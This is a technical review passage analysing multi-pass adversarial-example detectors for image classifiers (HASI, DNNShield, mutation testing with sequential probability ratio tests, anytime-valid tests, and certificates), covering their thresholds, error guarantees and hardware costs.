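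The long HASI paper gives figures for benign and adversarial inputs together. More than 65% needed only one perturbed pass, and fewer than 3% needed three or four. It's unclear why the first figure is lower than DNNShield's. The DNNShield paper reports that roughly 80% of its adversarial inputs were also beyond the outer thresholds after one pass, so adversarial inputs taking longer to settle may not explain the difference.

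The 80% figure partly results from how the thresholds were chosen. If t₁′ is set so that about 80% of benign distances fall below it, about 80% of benign inputs will stop after one pass. A higher t₁′ would let more inputs stop after one pass, but the detector would then accept more attacks on that pass. The figures also include wrong decisions, such as flagging a benign image on its first pass.

The attack success rate is a better measure of whether the extra passes help. It dropped quickly over the first one or two perturbed passes in the DNNShield experiments and then stayed mostly constant, while in the HASI experiments it levelled off after one to three. This fits the earlier calculation, in which most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few passes.

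### Moving the outer thresholds

Both papers test how much the outer thresholds matter. Samavatian and colleagues varied t₁′ from 0.05 to t₁ in steps of 0.1. For each value, they varied t₂′ from t₂ to 1.95 and averaged the error rates separately for benign and adversarial inputs.

The choice of thresholds made little difference on ResNet50. Its distances are less spread out than VGG16's, so moving a threshold changes the result for few images. VGG16 was more sensitive, and the thresholds allowed a small trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

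When t₁′ equals t₁ and t₂′ equals t₂, the first distance is tested against the same thresholds as the later averages. When t₁′ is 0.05, nearly every benign image needs a second pass. Since ResNet50's error rates barely changed with t₁′, an operator could probably set it close to t₁ and save passes with little loss of accuracy. On VGG16, the operator would first have to check how this affects both kinds of error. Averaging over t₂′ may also hide some threshold combinations that work badly.

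The study did not vary the inner thresholds, although they determine the result for every input that gets past the first pass. It therefore shows that the outer thresholds need not be set precisely on one of the two models, but not that the whole procedure is insensitive to its thresholds.

### Inputs that stay between the thresholds

More passes bring the average closer to the input's typical distance. If that distance is between t₁ and t₂, the average will eventually settle between them too, and more passes will never provide a good basis for deciding either way.

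Many such inputs leave the band early by chance. Suppose an input has a typical distance of 0.75, halfway between the inner thresholds, and each pass again has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows how often the detector would reach a decision by each pass, not counting acceptance at the limit.

| Perturbed passes | Decided so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% |
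| 4 | 64% |
| 8 | 70% |

These decisions are split about equally between acceptances and flags, so the result for this input is close to a coin toss. Doubling the limit from 4 to 8 adds only 6 points. Even if most inputs stop after two passes, an operator can't conclude that the evidence was clear in each case.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with training data. If two classes overlap in the features a model uses, more examples won't help it determine which class an input in the overlap belongs to. Here the classes are benign and adversarial inputs, and their typical distances overlap. Separating them would take a different kind of noise or a different score.

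The passes may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. To save work, HASI can start a perturbed pass partway through the network and reuse results from an earlier one, including some of its noise. If the errors of any two passes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

where s is the standard deviation of one pass. With ρ = 0.2, four passes reduce the random error to 0.63s, compared with 0.5s for independent passes, and no number of passes can bring it below 0.45s. The real correlation is unknown. At the amount of reuse that Samavatian and colleagues chose, attack success rose only marginally, so the shared noise seems to have done little harm in their tests.

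### When the passes run out

An input that reaches the limit without a decision has an average between t₁ and t₂. HASI and DNNShield accept such an input, so their final test is only whether the average is above t₂.

Accepting undecided inputs favours availability over security. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) treats the integrity of inputs and model parameters, which lets users trust a prediction, as a separate aim from the availability of the service, which a denial-of-service attack can disrupt. No benign user is refused merely because the detector couldn't decide, but an attacker only has to keep the average below 0.9 instead of bringing it below 0.6.

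The simplest alternative is to reject every undecided input. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of them are adversarial and on the cost of each mistake. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish the costs of a correct prediction, a rejection and a wrong prediction. If a correct prediction costs nothing, a rejection costs C_r, an accepted attack costs C_e, and a share q of the undecided inputs are adversarial, then rejecting them all is cheaper when

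$$q\,C_e > C_r$$

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, and 5% of adversarial inputs and 1% of benign ones reach the limit. That leaves 5 attacks and 999 benign inputs undecided, so q is about 0.5%. Rejecting them all makes sense only if an accepted attack does more than about 200 times as much harm as a rejection. If half of all inputs were adversarial, q would be 83%, and an attack would only have to do 1.2 times as much harm. Accepting by default is therefore reasonable for a service that is rarely attacked, but a poor choice for one that is constantly attacked or where a single error could be very harmful.

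The detector could also send undecided inputs to a person. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that this still saves time if people handle only a few cases. It suits adversarial images particularly well when the change is too small to see, because the reviewer only has to identify what the image shows, not whether anyone has tampered with it. In the example, a person would review 1,004 of the 100,000 images. This could work for medical scans but would be too slow for a moving car. An attacker could also overload the reviewers by submitting many borderline images.

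A third option is to compare the average distance of a still-undecided input with a single final threshold between t₁ and t₂. Placing it at t₂ gives the current rule, and placing it at t₁ rejects every undecided input. At 0.75, the detector would accept an average of 0.74 and flag one of 0.76. The evidence for either decision would be weak, but the detector would at least use the distances already measured. The operator could choose the threshold by running the complete procedure on benign images and counting the false alarms at each value.

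Factory inspection plans offer a more gradual version. *Multiple sampling plans of given strength* (Hald and Møller, 1976) describes a set of plans from a US military standard that take up to seven samples from a batch. The designers of these plans narrowed the gap between the acceptance and rejection limits over the last two stages. A detector with M = 8 could similarly keep its inner thresholds at 0.6 and 0.9 through the sixth pass, move them to 0.68 and 0.82 for the seventh, and use 0.75 for both on the last. An input would then be less likely to reach the last pass undecided and have its result depend on a single cutoff.

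Samavatian and colleagues don't compare any of these alternatives in their threshold study. In the HASI tests, fewer than 3% of inputs needed three or four perturbed passes, so with M = 4, the choice would have changed the result for fewer than 3% of them. That share could be much higher if an attacker aimed for the band.

### No stated error bound

The four thresholds come from the measured distances of benign and adversarial images, with no limit on the full procedure's error rate. Calibrating each threshold separately wouldn't provide a useful limit, because the detector has several chances to raise a false alarm.

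Suppose 1% of benign inputs have a first distance above t₂′ and, if the detector ran every pass, 5% would have an average above t₂ at each later pass. With M = 4, the total false positive rate could be as high as 1% + 3 × 5% = 16%. With M = 8, it could be as high as 36%. The thresholds alone aren't enough to calculate the actual rate, but it should be much lower because the same inputs tend to exceed the threshold repeatedly and many benign inputs stop before the later checks.

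As with a single threshold, an operator can measure the false positive rate on fresh benign images, as long as the test runs the complete procedure, including the rule at the limit. If M changes, the operator needs to measure the rate again.

Benign images can't provide a bound on missed attacks. HASI and DNNShield lack such a bound, as do many other detectors. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes many detectors supported only by test results, with no certified guarantee. A procedure can still control the errors caused by random noise between passes. Wang and colleagues' mutation-testing detector does this by deriving its stopping rule from error rates chosen in advance.

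## Stopping early with a statistical test

Wang and colleagues decide when to stop by applying the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical test from the 1940s, to an input's label change rate. The test limits the errors caused by random noise, no matter how often the detector checks its result.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose that noise changes a benign image's label in 5% of passes, and that the detector flags an image when more than 10% of its passes so far have changed the label. If the detector runs 100 passes and checks once at the end, it flags the image only if at least 11 passes changed the label, which has about a 1.1% chance of happening. If it checks after every pass, a single label change in the first nine passes is enough to flag the image, because one in nine is more than 10%. The chance of at least one change in those nine passes is 1 − 0.95⁹,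 or about 37%.

Most of these false alarms come from the early checks, when one label change has a large effect on the share. Requiring a minimum number of passes would help, but each later check would still add some risk.

Adding passes when a result is unclear causes the same problem. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives an example from randomized smoothing, where an analyst estimates how often a class wins on noisy copies of an image. With an ordinary confidence interval, the analyst has to fix the number of copies in advance, for example at 100,000. If ten copies would have been enough to show that the image won't get a guarantee, the other 99,990 are wasted. But if 100,000 copies are too few, the analyst can't just add more and calculate a new interval, because the first interval has already used up the permitted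 error.

### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published the classic solution in 1945. In a detector, his test compares two specific label change rates, a low one and a high one. After n passes with z label changes, it divides the probability of these results under the low rate by their probability under the high rate:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{low}}^{\,z}\,(1-p_{\text{low}})^{n-z}}{p_{\text{high}}^{\,z}\,(1-p_{\text{high}})^{n-z}}$$

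R starts at 1. Every unchanged label raises it, and every label change lowers it. Let α be the permitted chance of clearing an input whose rate is the high one, and β the permitted chance of flagging an input whose rate is the low one. The detector then follows this rule after each pass:

$$\text{clear if } R \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{flag if } R \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

If R is between the limits, the detector runs another pass. With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

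Every possible series of results that ends with R at 19 or more is at least 19 times as probable under the low rate as under the high rate. The probabilities of all these series add up to at most 1 under the low rate, so they add up to at most 1/19, or 5.3%, under the high rate. An input with the high rate therefore has at most a 5.3% chance of being wrongly cleared, which is slightly above 5% because Wald's formulas for the limits are approximations. The same reasoning limits wrong flags. Both bounds hold for any number of checks, because the argument covers every point at which the test could stop.

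### Model mutation testing

In software engineering, mutation testing means making small changes to a program to find out whether its tests catch them. Wang and colleagues apply the changes to a neural network and call each altered copy a mutant. They make mutants in four ways:

- Gaussian fuzzing replaces randomly chosen weights with random values. These come from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the layer's weights.
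- Weight shuffling rearranges the weights of randomly chosen neurons.
- Neuron switching exchanges the weights of neurons in the same layer.
- Neuron activation inversion multiplies the weights of randomly chosen neurons by −1.

The mutation rate sets how much of the network changes. The CIFAR-10 network has 7,914 neurons, so at a rate of 0.5%, inversion affects 40 of them. Some mutants classify badly even on ordinary images, so Wang and colleagues discard any mutant whose test accuracy is below 90% of the original's, or about 81.5% for this network.

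To check an input, the detector runs the original network once and then one mutant after another. The test decides whether the input's label change rate is above a threshold h. Because no number of passes can settle the question when the rate is exactly h, Wang and colleagues leave a margin δ on either side and use h − δ and h + δ as the test's low and high rates.

### The CIFAR-10 test in numbers

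With inversion at 0.5%, correctly classified CIFAR-10 images changed label under 5.05% of mutants on average, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.91 points. Wang and colleagues use the upper end of that interval, 5.96%, as the threshold. The margin is one tenth of the threshold, about 0.6 points, so the test compares a rate of 5.36% with one of 6.56%. Both error limits are 5%.

Each label change multiplies R by

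$$\frac{0.0536}{0.0656} = 0.818$$

and each unchanged label multiplies it by

$$\frac{0.9464}{0.9344} = 1.013$$

Flagging an input takes at least 15 label changes, because 0.818 must be raised to the 15th power to fall below 1/19. Clearing an input takes 233 unchanged labels in a row. It takes so many because label changes are rare under both hypotheses, so an unchanged label is almost as likely under the high rate as under the low one and provides very little evidence.

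The stopping rule can also be written in terms of the share of label changes so far:

$$\text{flag above } 0.059 + \frac{13.8}{n}, \qquad \text{clear below } 0.059 - \frac{13.8}{n}$$

After 20 passes, the detector flags an input only if at least about 75% of the passes changed its label. After 200 passes, about 13% is enough. The limits start far apart and move closer together as the estimate becomes more reliable, whereas HASI and DNNShield use fixed inner thresholds.

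Logarithms give the average number of passes for an attacked input, because they turn the repeated multiplication into addition. A label change adds −0.2007 to ln R, and an unchanged label adds 0.0127. Carlini-Wagner images changed label under 34% of mutants on average. For an input with this rate, the average change per pass is

$$0.34 \times (-0.2007) + 0.66 \times 0.0127 \approx -0.06$$

The flagging limit is ln(1/19) = −2.94, so the detector reaches it after about 49 passes on average. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

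| Label change rate of the input | Average passes needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 233 |
| 5.05%, the average for normal images | about 1,500 |
| 5.96%, the threshold | about 3,400 |
| 10% | about 340 |
| 34% | about 49 |
| 48% | about 33 |

### Benign inputs can take the longest

Even the most stable benign image needs 233 passes, nearly five times as many as the typical Carlini-Wagner image. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, the detector spends more than 99.9% of its passes on benign inputs, so the average for attacked inputs is almost useless for estimating total computation.

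Wang and colleagues say that normal inputs typically need more mutants than adversarial ones. They attribute this to testing against the normal label change rate, which they chose because a new attack's rate is unknown. An earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, applied the test to changes in the image. On MNIST, with the lowest threshold tested, normal images took 132 passes on average, while images from JSMA, an attack that alters a few pixels strongly, took 13. On CIFAR-10, normal images took fewer passes than attacked ones, 48 compared with 68 to 80. The CIFAR-10 threshold was about 24%, more than 100 times the MNIST threshold, and an unchanged label is stronger evidence that an input is normal when the threshold is high.

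The narrow margin also means the test needs more passes. It has to distinguish a rate of 5.36% from one of 6.56%, although the average rates for the attacks on CIFAR-10 ranged from 22% to 48%. A test comparing 6% with 20% would clear an input after 19 unchanged labels and flag one after three changes in a row. For a rate of 34%, it would need about 10 passes on average instead of 49. But it would offer no guarantee for inputs with rates between 6% and 20%, which a weak or unfamiliar attack might produce.

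### The reported results

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for each kind of mutant. The attacked group includes unaltered images that the network misclassified. The last column is the average number of mutants used on that group.

| Mutants made by | Attacked inputs caught | Normal inputs flagged | Mutants used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation inversion | 90.6% | 26.0% | 86.1 |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 85.5% | 20.7% | 121.7 |
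| Weight shuffling | 74.8% | 18.4% | 176.2 |
| Neuron switching | 56.6% | 15.4% | 303 |

Inversion was best at catching attacks, but it also flagged the most normal inputs. Its average of 86 mutants is higher than the 33 to 63 passes calculated from the average label change rates of the groups tested. Label change rates vary within a group, and inputs near the threshold take far longer. An input with a rate of 10% needs about 340 passes, so a few such inputs can raise the average considerably.

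Wang and colleagues also tried thresholds two and three times as high. The detector then flagged fewer normal inputs, but it caught fewer attacks and needed more mutants. It needed more mutants because the margin stayed at 0.6 points, even though an unchanged label counts for more when the threshold is higher. With the threshold doubled to 11.9%, the test has to separate 11.3% from 12.5%, which are proportionally closer together than the two rates at the original threshold. An input with a rate of 34% would need about 118 passes instead of 49.

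### When the mutants run out

In theory, Wald's test always reaches a decision eventually, but Wang and colleagues had only 500 mutants for each mutation rate. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the detector can clear an input after the 500th mutant if at most 15 mutants changed the input's label, and can flag it if at least 44 did. An input with 16 to 43 label changes (3.2% to 8.6%) remains undecided, and the average rate for normal images falls within this range.

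Wang and colleagues don't say what happens to such an input. Their published algorithm keeps making mutants with no upper limit. As written, it also calculates R only after a label change, so it would never clear an input whose label never changed.

The results for neuron switching suggest that the software didn't follow the published description exactly. At the stated mutation rate, no group of attacked images averaged more than 0.86% label changes, or about 4 in 500 mutants. With a margin of one tenth, the detector needs at least 15 label changes to flag an input, whatever the threshold. Yet it reportedly caught 56.6% of the attacked inputs. Either the settings were different or the software flagged some inputs without reaching the limit.

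The earlier paper's figures have a similar problem. With its stated settings for the lowest MNIST threshold, clearing an image would take 4,322 unchanged labels in a row, but the paper capped the test at 2,000 passes per image and reported an average of 132 for normal images. Flagging an image would take at least nine label changes, but the reported average for JSMA images was 3.6. The pass counts therefore support the general pattern but not the exact number of passes the test needs.

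Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *GGT*, later set the limit at 100 mutants because they considered 500 too many for real applications. Their pseudocode returns no verdict when the test reaches this limit. With error limits of 5% and a margin of one tenth, 100 unchanged labels are enough to clear an input only if the threshold is above roughly 13%. With a lower threshold, every benign input would either trigger a false alarm or reach the limit undecided, so the result for nearly all normal traffic would depend on the unspecified rule for undecided inputs.

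Under this limit, model mutation testing caught 74.7% of attacked inputs on CIFAR-10 with an average of 51 mutants. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it caught only 44.8% with 77 mutants. The label change rate still separated attacked inputs from clean ones well on SVHN, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.97 for inversion, depending on the attack. The threshold and the limit on mutants therefore probably account for some of the missed attacks.

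Chen and colleagues found that high-confidence attacks were harder to detect. For attacked images that the network classified with more than 90% confidence, detection fell to 58.7% on CIFAR-10 and 32.6% on SVHN. They argue that the mutants' decision boundaries are too similar to the original network's to affect inputs far from that boundary.

Their own detector uses the same statistical test with more varied networks. It removes about 95% of the connections between groups of neurons, in a different random pattern each time, and retrains what is left. On CIFAR-10, this detector caught 93.6% of attacked inputs with an average of 30 networks, and 94.3% of high-confidence attacked inputs. Changing the networks improved both accuracy and speed.

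### What the error limits cover

The published algorithm reports an input as adversarial "with error bounded by β". The test does not guarantee that at most 5% of benign inputs will raise an alarm, or that an alarm has at most a 5% chance of being false, though a reader could take the phrase to mean either.

If an input's true label change rate is 5.36% or less, the test has at most about a 5% chance of flagging it. If the rate is 6.56% or more, the test has at most about a 5% chance of clearing it. There is no guarantee between these rates. Forcing a decision when the mutants run out can also add errors.

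A normal image can have a high label change rate, so the test can be right about the rate and still flag an image that isn't adversarial. This probably explains many of the 26% of normal CIFAR-10 inputs that the detector flagged. The threshold comes from the average rate for normal images, and individual images vary widely around that average. If the interval of ±0.91 points is the usual one for the mean of 1,000 images, the images' rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Many rates must then be close to zero, while others are well above 5.96%.

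More passes wouldn't solve this problem, because the detector would flag benign images with high label change rates even more reliably. The operator would have to calibrate the threshold on the rates of individual benign images to hold false alarms near 5%. The test also can't limit the number of missed attacks, because an attack may have a low label change rate.

Even the guarantee about the rate requires the passes to be independent. Passes through fresh random mutants are independent, but passes through a reused set may not be. If the detector uses the same mutants in the same order every time and the first 50 are unusually disruptive, they will raise the apparent label change rate of every input. The errors on different inputs then occur together instead of averaging out.

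### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Newer methods don't require the analyst to choose two rates or a stopping rule in advance. The study of randomized smoothing uses confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every pass, and the chance that *any* of these intervals misses the true value is at most α. The analyst can therefore check the results after each pass and stop at any time.

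An analyst can build a confidence sequence by dividing the permitted error among many checks. The analyst might recalculate the interval after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes and so on, allowing less error at each successive check so that the total never exceeds 5%. Because the number of passes doubles between checks, 100,000 passes require only 17 checks. In randomized smoothing, this lets the analyst stop early on clear images and continue on difficult ones. A detector could use the same method to estimate a label change rate from noisy passes.

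Another approach treats the test as a series of bets. *The Price of Peeking* (2026), a study of detecting information leaks from cryptographic hardware, describes a gambler who bets against the hypothesis under test. If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average. The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-process, a quantity that never goes below zero and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the resulting limit on false alarms:

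$$P\left(E_\tau \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

Here E is the wealth and τ is the time when the test stops, which may depend on the results so far. With α at 5%, the detector can raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

For a label change rate, the hypothesis could be that the rate is at most 5.96%. A gambler who starts with 1 might multiply the wealth after each pass by

$$1 + 3\,(X - 0.0596)$$

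where X is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. A label change multiplies the wealth by 3.82, and an unchanged label multiplies it by 0.82. If the true rate is 5.96%, the average factor is exactly 1, and if it is lower, the average factor is below 1. Three label changes in a row bring the wealth to 56, enough for an alarm. For an input with a rate of 34%, the detector needs about 9 passes on average, compared with 49 in the original test.

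This betting test can't show that an input is normal. The operator could stop the test after 30 passes and accept every input that hasn't raised an alarm by then. The bound on false alarms would still hold, since stopping sooner can't create more alarms, but there would be no bound on missed attacks. The guarantee also concerns only the label change rate, so the detector could still flag many normal images whose labels change often.

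### The no-flip certificate

For some inputs, a detector may be able to skip the perturbed passes altogether. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, from October 2026, describes a certificate that uses only the logit margin from the reference pass to predict that none of a fixed set of mild changes will alter the label.

The operator runs all the changes on a set of calibration images, which need no labels. For each image, the operator multiplies the largest logit displacement by √2. By the margin inequality, the label can't change if the margin is greater than this value. The operator then picks a cutoff from these values in the same way as a detection threshold (the 951st smallest of 1,000 for an error level of 5%). The detector certifies a new image if its margin is above the cutoff.

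The guarantee is

$$P(\text{certified and the label changes}) \le \beta$$

where β is the chosen error level. If a certified image does change label, its own scaled displacement must be at least as large as its margin, and therefore above the cutoff. For a new image from the same source as the calibration images, the chance of this is at most β.

Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs with convolutional networks and vision transformers. The table shows the average results.

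| Error level β | Images certified | Certified, but label changed | Accuracy on certified images | Accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run exceeded its limit. In the worst run at the 5% level, a certified image changed label in 0.3% of cases. The certificate is conservative partly because the inequality covers the worst case, while most displacements also affect other classes or point in less harmful directions.

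The guarantee limits the failure rate across all images, not just certified ones. If 23.2% of images get a certificate, a 5% failure rate across all images would mean that up to 22% of the certified images change label. The measured share was about 0.1%. When few images qualify, the guarantee can hold trivially. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of images got a certificate at the 5% level, so the failure rate across all images couldn't have exceeded 1.2% even if every certified image had changed label. For the transformers on STL-10, 63.5% qualified.

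If the detector runs the same number of perturbed passes on every image, skipping them for certified images would save about 23% of the passes on average. The operator would have to recalibrate the certificate for the detector's noise. The largest displacement would tend to grow with the number of random passes, so fewer images would qualify. The certificate also predicts only the label, so a detector based on output distances might still flag a certified image. For example, a change from (1.00, 0, 0) to (0.51, 0.49, 0) keeps the top class but has an L1 distance of 0.98.

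A confident attack could satisfy the certificate before the detector runs any perturbed passes. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker only has to set the confidence parameter k above the cutoff, and PGD often produces large margins without such a setting. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover these images because they don't come from the same distribution as the calibration set. In some cases, the certificate may correctly predict that the label will survive every mild change, even though the label is wrong. High accuracy on certified benign images therefore doesn't protect against these attacks.

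Kalita and Singh recommend the certificate as a low-compute guarantee against small changes, and consistency checks for when confidence is unreliable. Confidence is unreliable on adversarial inputs. A detector that skipped certified inputs would not test many of the high-confidence inputs to which DNNShield applies its strongest noise. The operator could test a random share of certified images, but this would save less compute and leave the rest unchecked.

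## What the extra passes cost

The cost of a multi-pass detector depends on how many perturbed passes an input needs and how expensive each one is.

### The expected cost of one input

Take the cost of one ordinary pass as the unit. Let N be the number of perturbed passes and r the price of one perturbed pass relative to the reference pass. The expected cost of an input is

$$C = 1 + r\,E[N], \qquad E[N] = \sum_{n=1}^{M} n\,P(N = n)$$

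The ratio r is the total compute for a perturbed pass, including making the noise and computing the output distance, divided by the compute for a clean pass. It is below 1 if the detector can skip part of the model's computation, and above 1 if making the noise takes a lot of compute.

Suppose that 80% of inputs stop after one perturbed pass, 10% after two and 10% at the limit, roughly in line with DNNShield's results for benign inputs. With M = 4, the expected number is

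$$E[N] = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.4$$

If a perturbed pass takes as much compute as an ordinary one (r = 1), the total is 2.4 passes. With M = 8, E[N] is 1.8 and the total is 2.8. A detector that always ran to the limit would need 5 or 9 passes, so stopping early saves more than half of them. If perturbed passes take half as much compute as ordinary ones, the totals fall to 1.7 and 1.9.

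### Average delay and worst-case delay

Doubling the limit M from 4 to 8 raises the average delay by 17%, but it raises the longest possible delay by 80%, from 5 passes to 9. Suppose a pass takes 10 milliseconds and a camera delivers 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. The average delay fits within that time, at 24 milliseconds with M = 4 and 28 with M = 8. But one frame in ten runs to the limit and takes 50 milliseconds with M = 4 or 90 with M = 8, so a system that needs every answer on time has to be designed for those frames.

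The detector can shorten the wait by running several perturbed passes as a batch. In HASI and DNNShield, the reference pass still has to come first because its confidence determines the amount of noise. The table compares three schedules using the same 80/10/10 split, with each perturbed pass requiring as much computation as an ordinary one. Delays are in units of one pass and assume the hardware has enough spare capacity to run a batch as quickly as a single pass.

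| Schedule | Average work, M = 4 | Average work, M = 8 | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass at a time | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5 or 9 |
| One perturbed pass, then the rest together | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3 |
| All perturbed passes together | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Running all the passes together loses all the savings from stopping early. The middle schedule keeps most of them, because only the 20% of inputs still undecided after the first perturbed pass go on to the batch. It can also reach the same decisions as the original loop, as long as the detector checks the batch's distances in order and stops at the first one that is decisive.

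Batching the passes also takes memory. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) notes that detectors which process several transformed copies of an input need much more memory, because the model has to hold the intermediate values for every copy. Noise in the weights also makes batching less efficient. An ordinary batch is efficient because many images share one set of weights, but in DNNShield every perturbed pass has its own set.

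A third way to avoid delay is to release the model's answer right after the reference pass and finish the check later. *AdvScan* (2026), which looks for attacks in a chip's power consumption during a single inference, offers this as an option for systems that can't accept any delay. The system may then act on a wrong answer before the alarm arrives.

### DNNShield's running times

Samavatian and colleagues ran both versions of their detector on a CPU, a consumer GPU, and an accelerator they built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. The table gives running times as multiples of the unprotected model's time on the same device.

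| Hardware | DNNShield | HASI |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA accelerator, ResNet50 | 1.53 | 1.6 |
| FPGA accelerator, VGG16 | 2 | 1.99 |
| CPU | 2.43 to 4.47 | 2.25 to 3 |
| GPU | 15 to 25 | 6 to 20 |

Both papers give inconsistent running times for the GPU. The DNNShield introduction gives 1.53 to 2 times the baseline, the same as for the accelerator. This is almost certainly a copying error, since the results section reports 15 to 25 times and explains why the GPU was so slow. The HASI abstract gives 14 to 20 times, but its results give 6 to 20.

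The GPU was slow mainly because of random number generation. DNNShield draws a random dropping rate for each filter, and Samavatian and colleagues found that the function they used did not seem to be optimised for the GPU. The program called it separately for every filter, and VGG16 has 4,224 filters in its convolutional layers alone. Drawing all the rates in a single call might remove much of the delay, so the slowdown of 15 to 25 times applies to this program and is not a limit for GPUs in general. Even a better program would probably not match the accelerator, because GPUs gain little from skipping weights that are scattered irregularly through a filter. If skipping weights saved no time, the formula gives a slowdown of about 2.4 to 2.8 times.

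Each ratio compares a device only with itself. The CPU's ratios look far better than the GPU's, but the CPU ran the networks so slowly to begin with that its total time was much longer than the GPU's.

### How the accelerator skips dropped weights

An image classifier mostly multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. A standard accelerator sends every weight through an array of multipliers that run in parallel. If a detector drops a weight by setting it to zero, the multiplier still uses a cycle on it, so this saves no time.

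Chips that skip zero weights already existed, but they typically rely on the same weights being zero every time, so that software can arrange the work in advance. DNNShield drops different weights in each pass. Its accelerator therefore arranges the work as it goes:

1. Software applies the cutoff for each filter and writes a bit mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights are still active.
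2. A scheduler puts filters with similar numbers of active weights into the same group.
3. The hardware uses the bit mask to find each filter's next active weight and the input that belongs to it. If a filter has no use for the current input, its multiplier can take a later one instead of waiting.

Grouping matters because the filters in a group run in parallel, so each group takes as long as its slowest filter. Suppose four filters have 90, 50, 88 and 52 active weights, and the chip runs two filters at a time, processing one weight per filter per cycle. In the original order, the pairs take 90 and 88 cycles, or 178 in total. If 90 is paired with 88 and 52 with 50, the pairs take 90 and 52 cycles, or 142 in total.

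The third step keeps the multipliers busy within a group. In a four-filter example from Samavatian and colleagues, the standard design completes 2 useful multiplications per cycle, while theirs completes 3.5. The HASI version also never loads dropped weights into the chip's weight buffers, which saves memory energy.

Skipping weights can't explain the whole saving. If the random dropping rates are spread evenly between zero and their limit, a filter loses half the limit on average, so even a limit of 100% would leave half of the weights in place and r at about 0.5. The total of 1.53 on ResNet50 means that r was at most 0.53, because every input needs at least one perturbed pass. If inputs needed 1.4 perturbed passes on average, r was about 0.38, which is too low for skipping alone. The rest of the saving probably comes from the accelerator's logic for reusing partial results from earlier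 passes. Samavatian and colleagues credit the hardware support for dropped weights with cutting the overhead by 15% and 30%, which also suggests that skipping was only part of the saving.

The time a perturbed pass takes varies between inputs because the noise grows with the model's confidence. When the model is confident about an input, the noise removes more weights, so the perturbed passes run faster. When the model is unsure, it keeps nearly all of its weights, and each perturbed pass takes almost as long as the reference pass.

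### Area, power and energy

The additions to the chip are small. DNNShield's accelerator uses 0.75% more memory blocks than the standard design, 1.1% more flip-flops (which store single bits) and 0.8% more lookup tables (which carry out logic). It needs no extra multipliers. It uses 0.6% more static power (drawn even when idle) and 4.5% more dynamic power (which depends on activity).

The paper's introduction gives overheads of under 2.65% for area and under 5.1% for power. These figures are sums of separate percentages, which is not valid because a 0.75% rise in one resource and a 1.1% rise in another do not make a 1.85% rise overall. Adding the watts gives a better total for power, which rises from 6.29 to 6.55 watts, or about 4%.

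Energy per input rises far more than power because the chip runs for longer. On ResNet50, if the chip draws 4% more power for 1.53 times as long, it uses about 1.6 times the energy. On VGG16, it uses about 2.1 times the energy. For a battery-powered device, the increase in energy matters more than the increase in power.

### Fewer passes do not always take less time

On a CPU, feature squeezing would have been about as fast as DNNShield. Feature squeezing needs at least four passes, so Samavatian and colleagues put its running time at four or more times the baseline, and DNNShield took up to 4.47 times the baseline on the CPU. DNNShield looks at least twice as fast as feature squeezing when it runs on its accelerator, but that compares a detector on specially built hardware with one that needs none.

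Shen and colleagues compare four detectors that need only a model's labels and confidence scores. MagNet, like Falcon, uses a neural network to make a changed version of the image. The Gaussian-noise detector repeatedly adds random noise and compares the labels.

| Detector | Runs of the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 4 | 0.02 s |
| MagNet | 2 | 0.18 s |
| Falcon | 2 | 0.20 s |
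| Gaussian-noise detector | about 1,000 | 4 s |

Falcon runs the model half as often as feature squeezing but takes ten times as long. Feature squeezing and the Gaussian-noise detector both take 4 to 5 milliseconds per run. At that rate, Falcon's two runs would take only about 0.01 seconds, so nearly all of its time must go into generating the noise. In the formula, its r is roughly 40.

Falcon's design makes more sense for its intended setting, where the model belongs to a commercial service and each query takes time and may cost money. Falcon sends two fewer queries than feature squeezing but spends about 0.19 seconds on noise. If the detector sends its queries one after another, Falcon is faster once a query takes longer than about 0.1 seconds. It also halves the total fee if the service charges per query.

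Simple changes to an image can also add a lot of processing time. The consistency score in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* takes seven passes. On a laptop GPU, it slowed VGG16 by a factor of 7.9 and MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, by a factor of 15.2. This is probably because rotating, blurring and compressing an image takes about the same time for any network, so it slows a fast one proportionally more.

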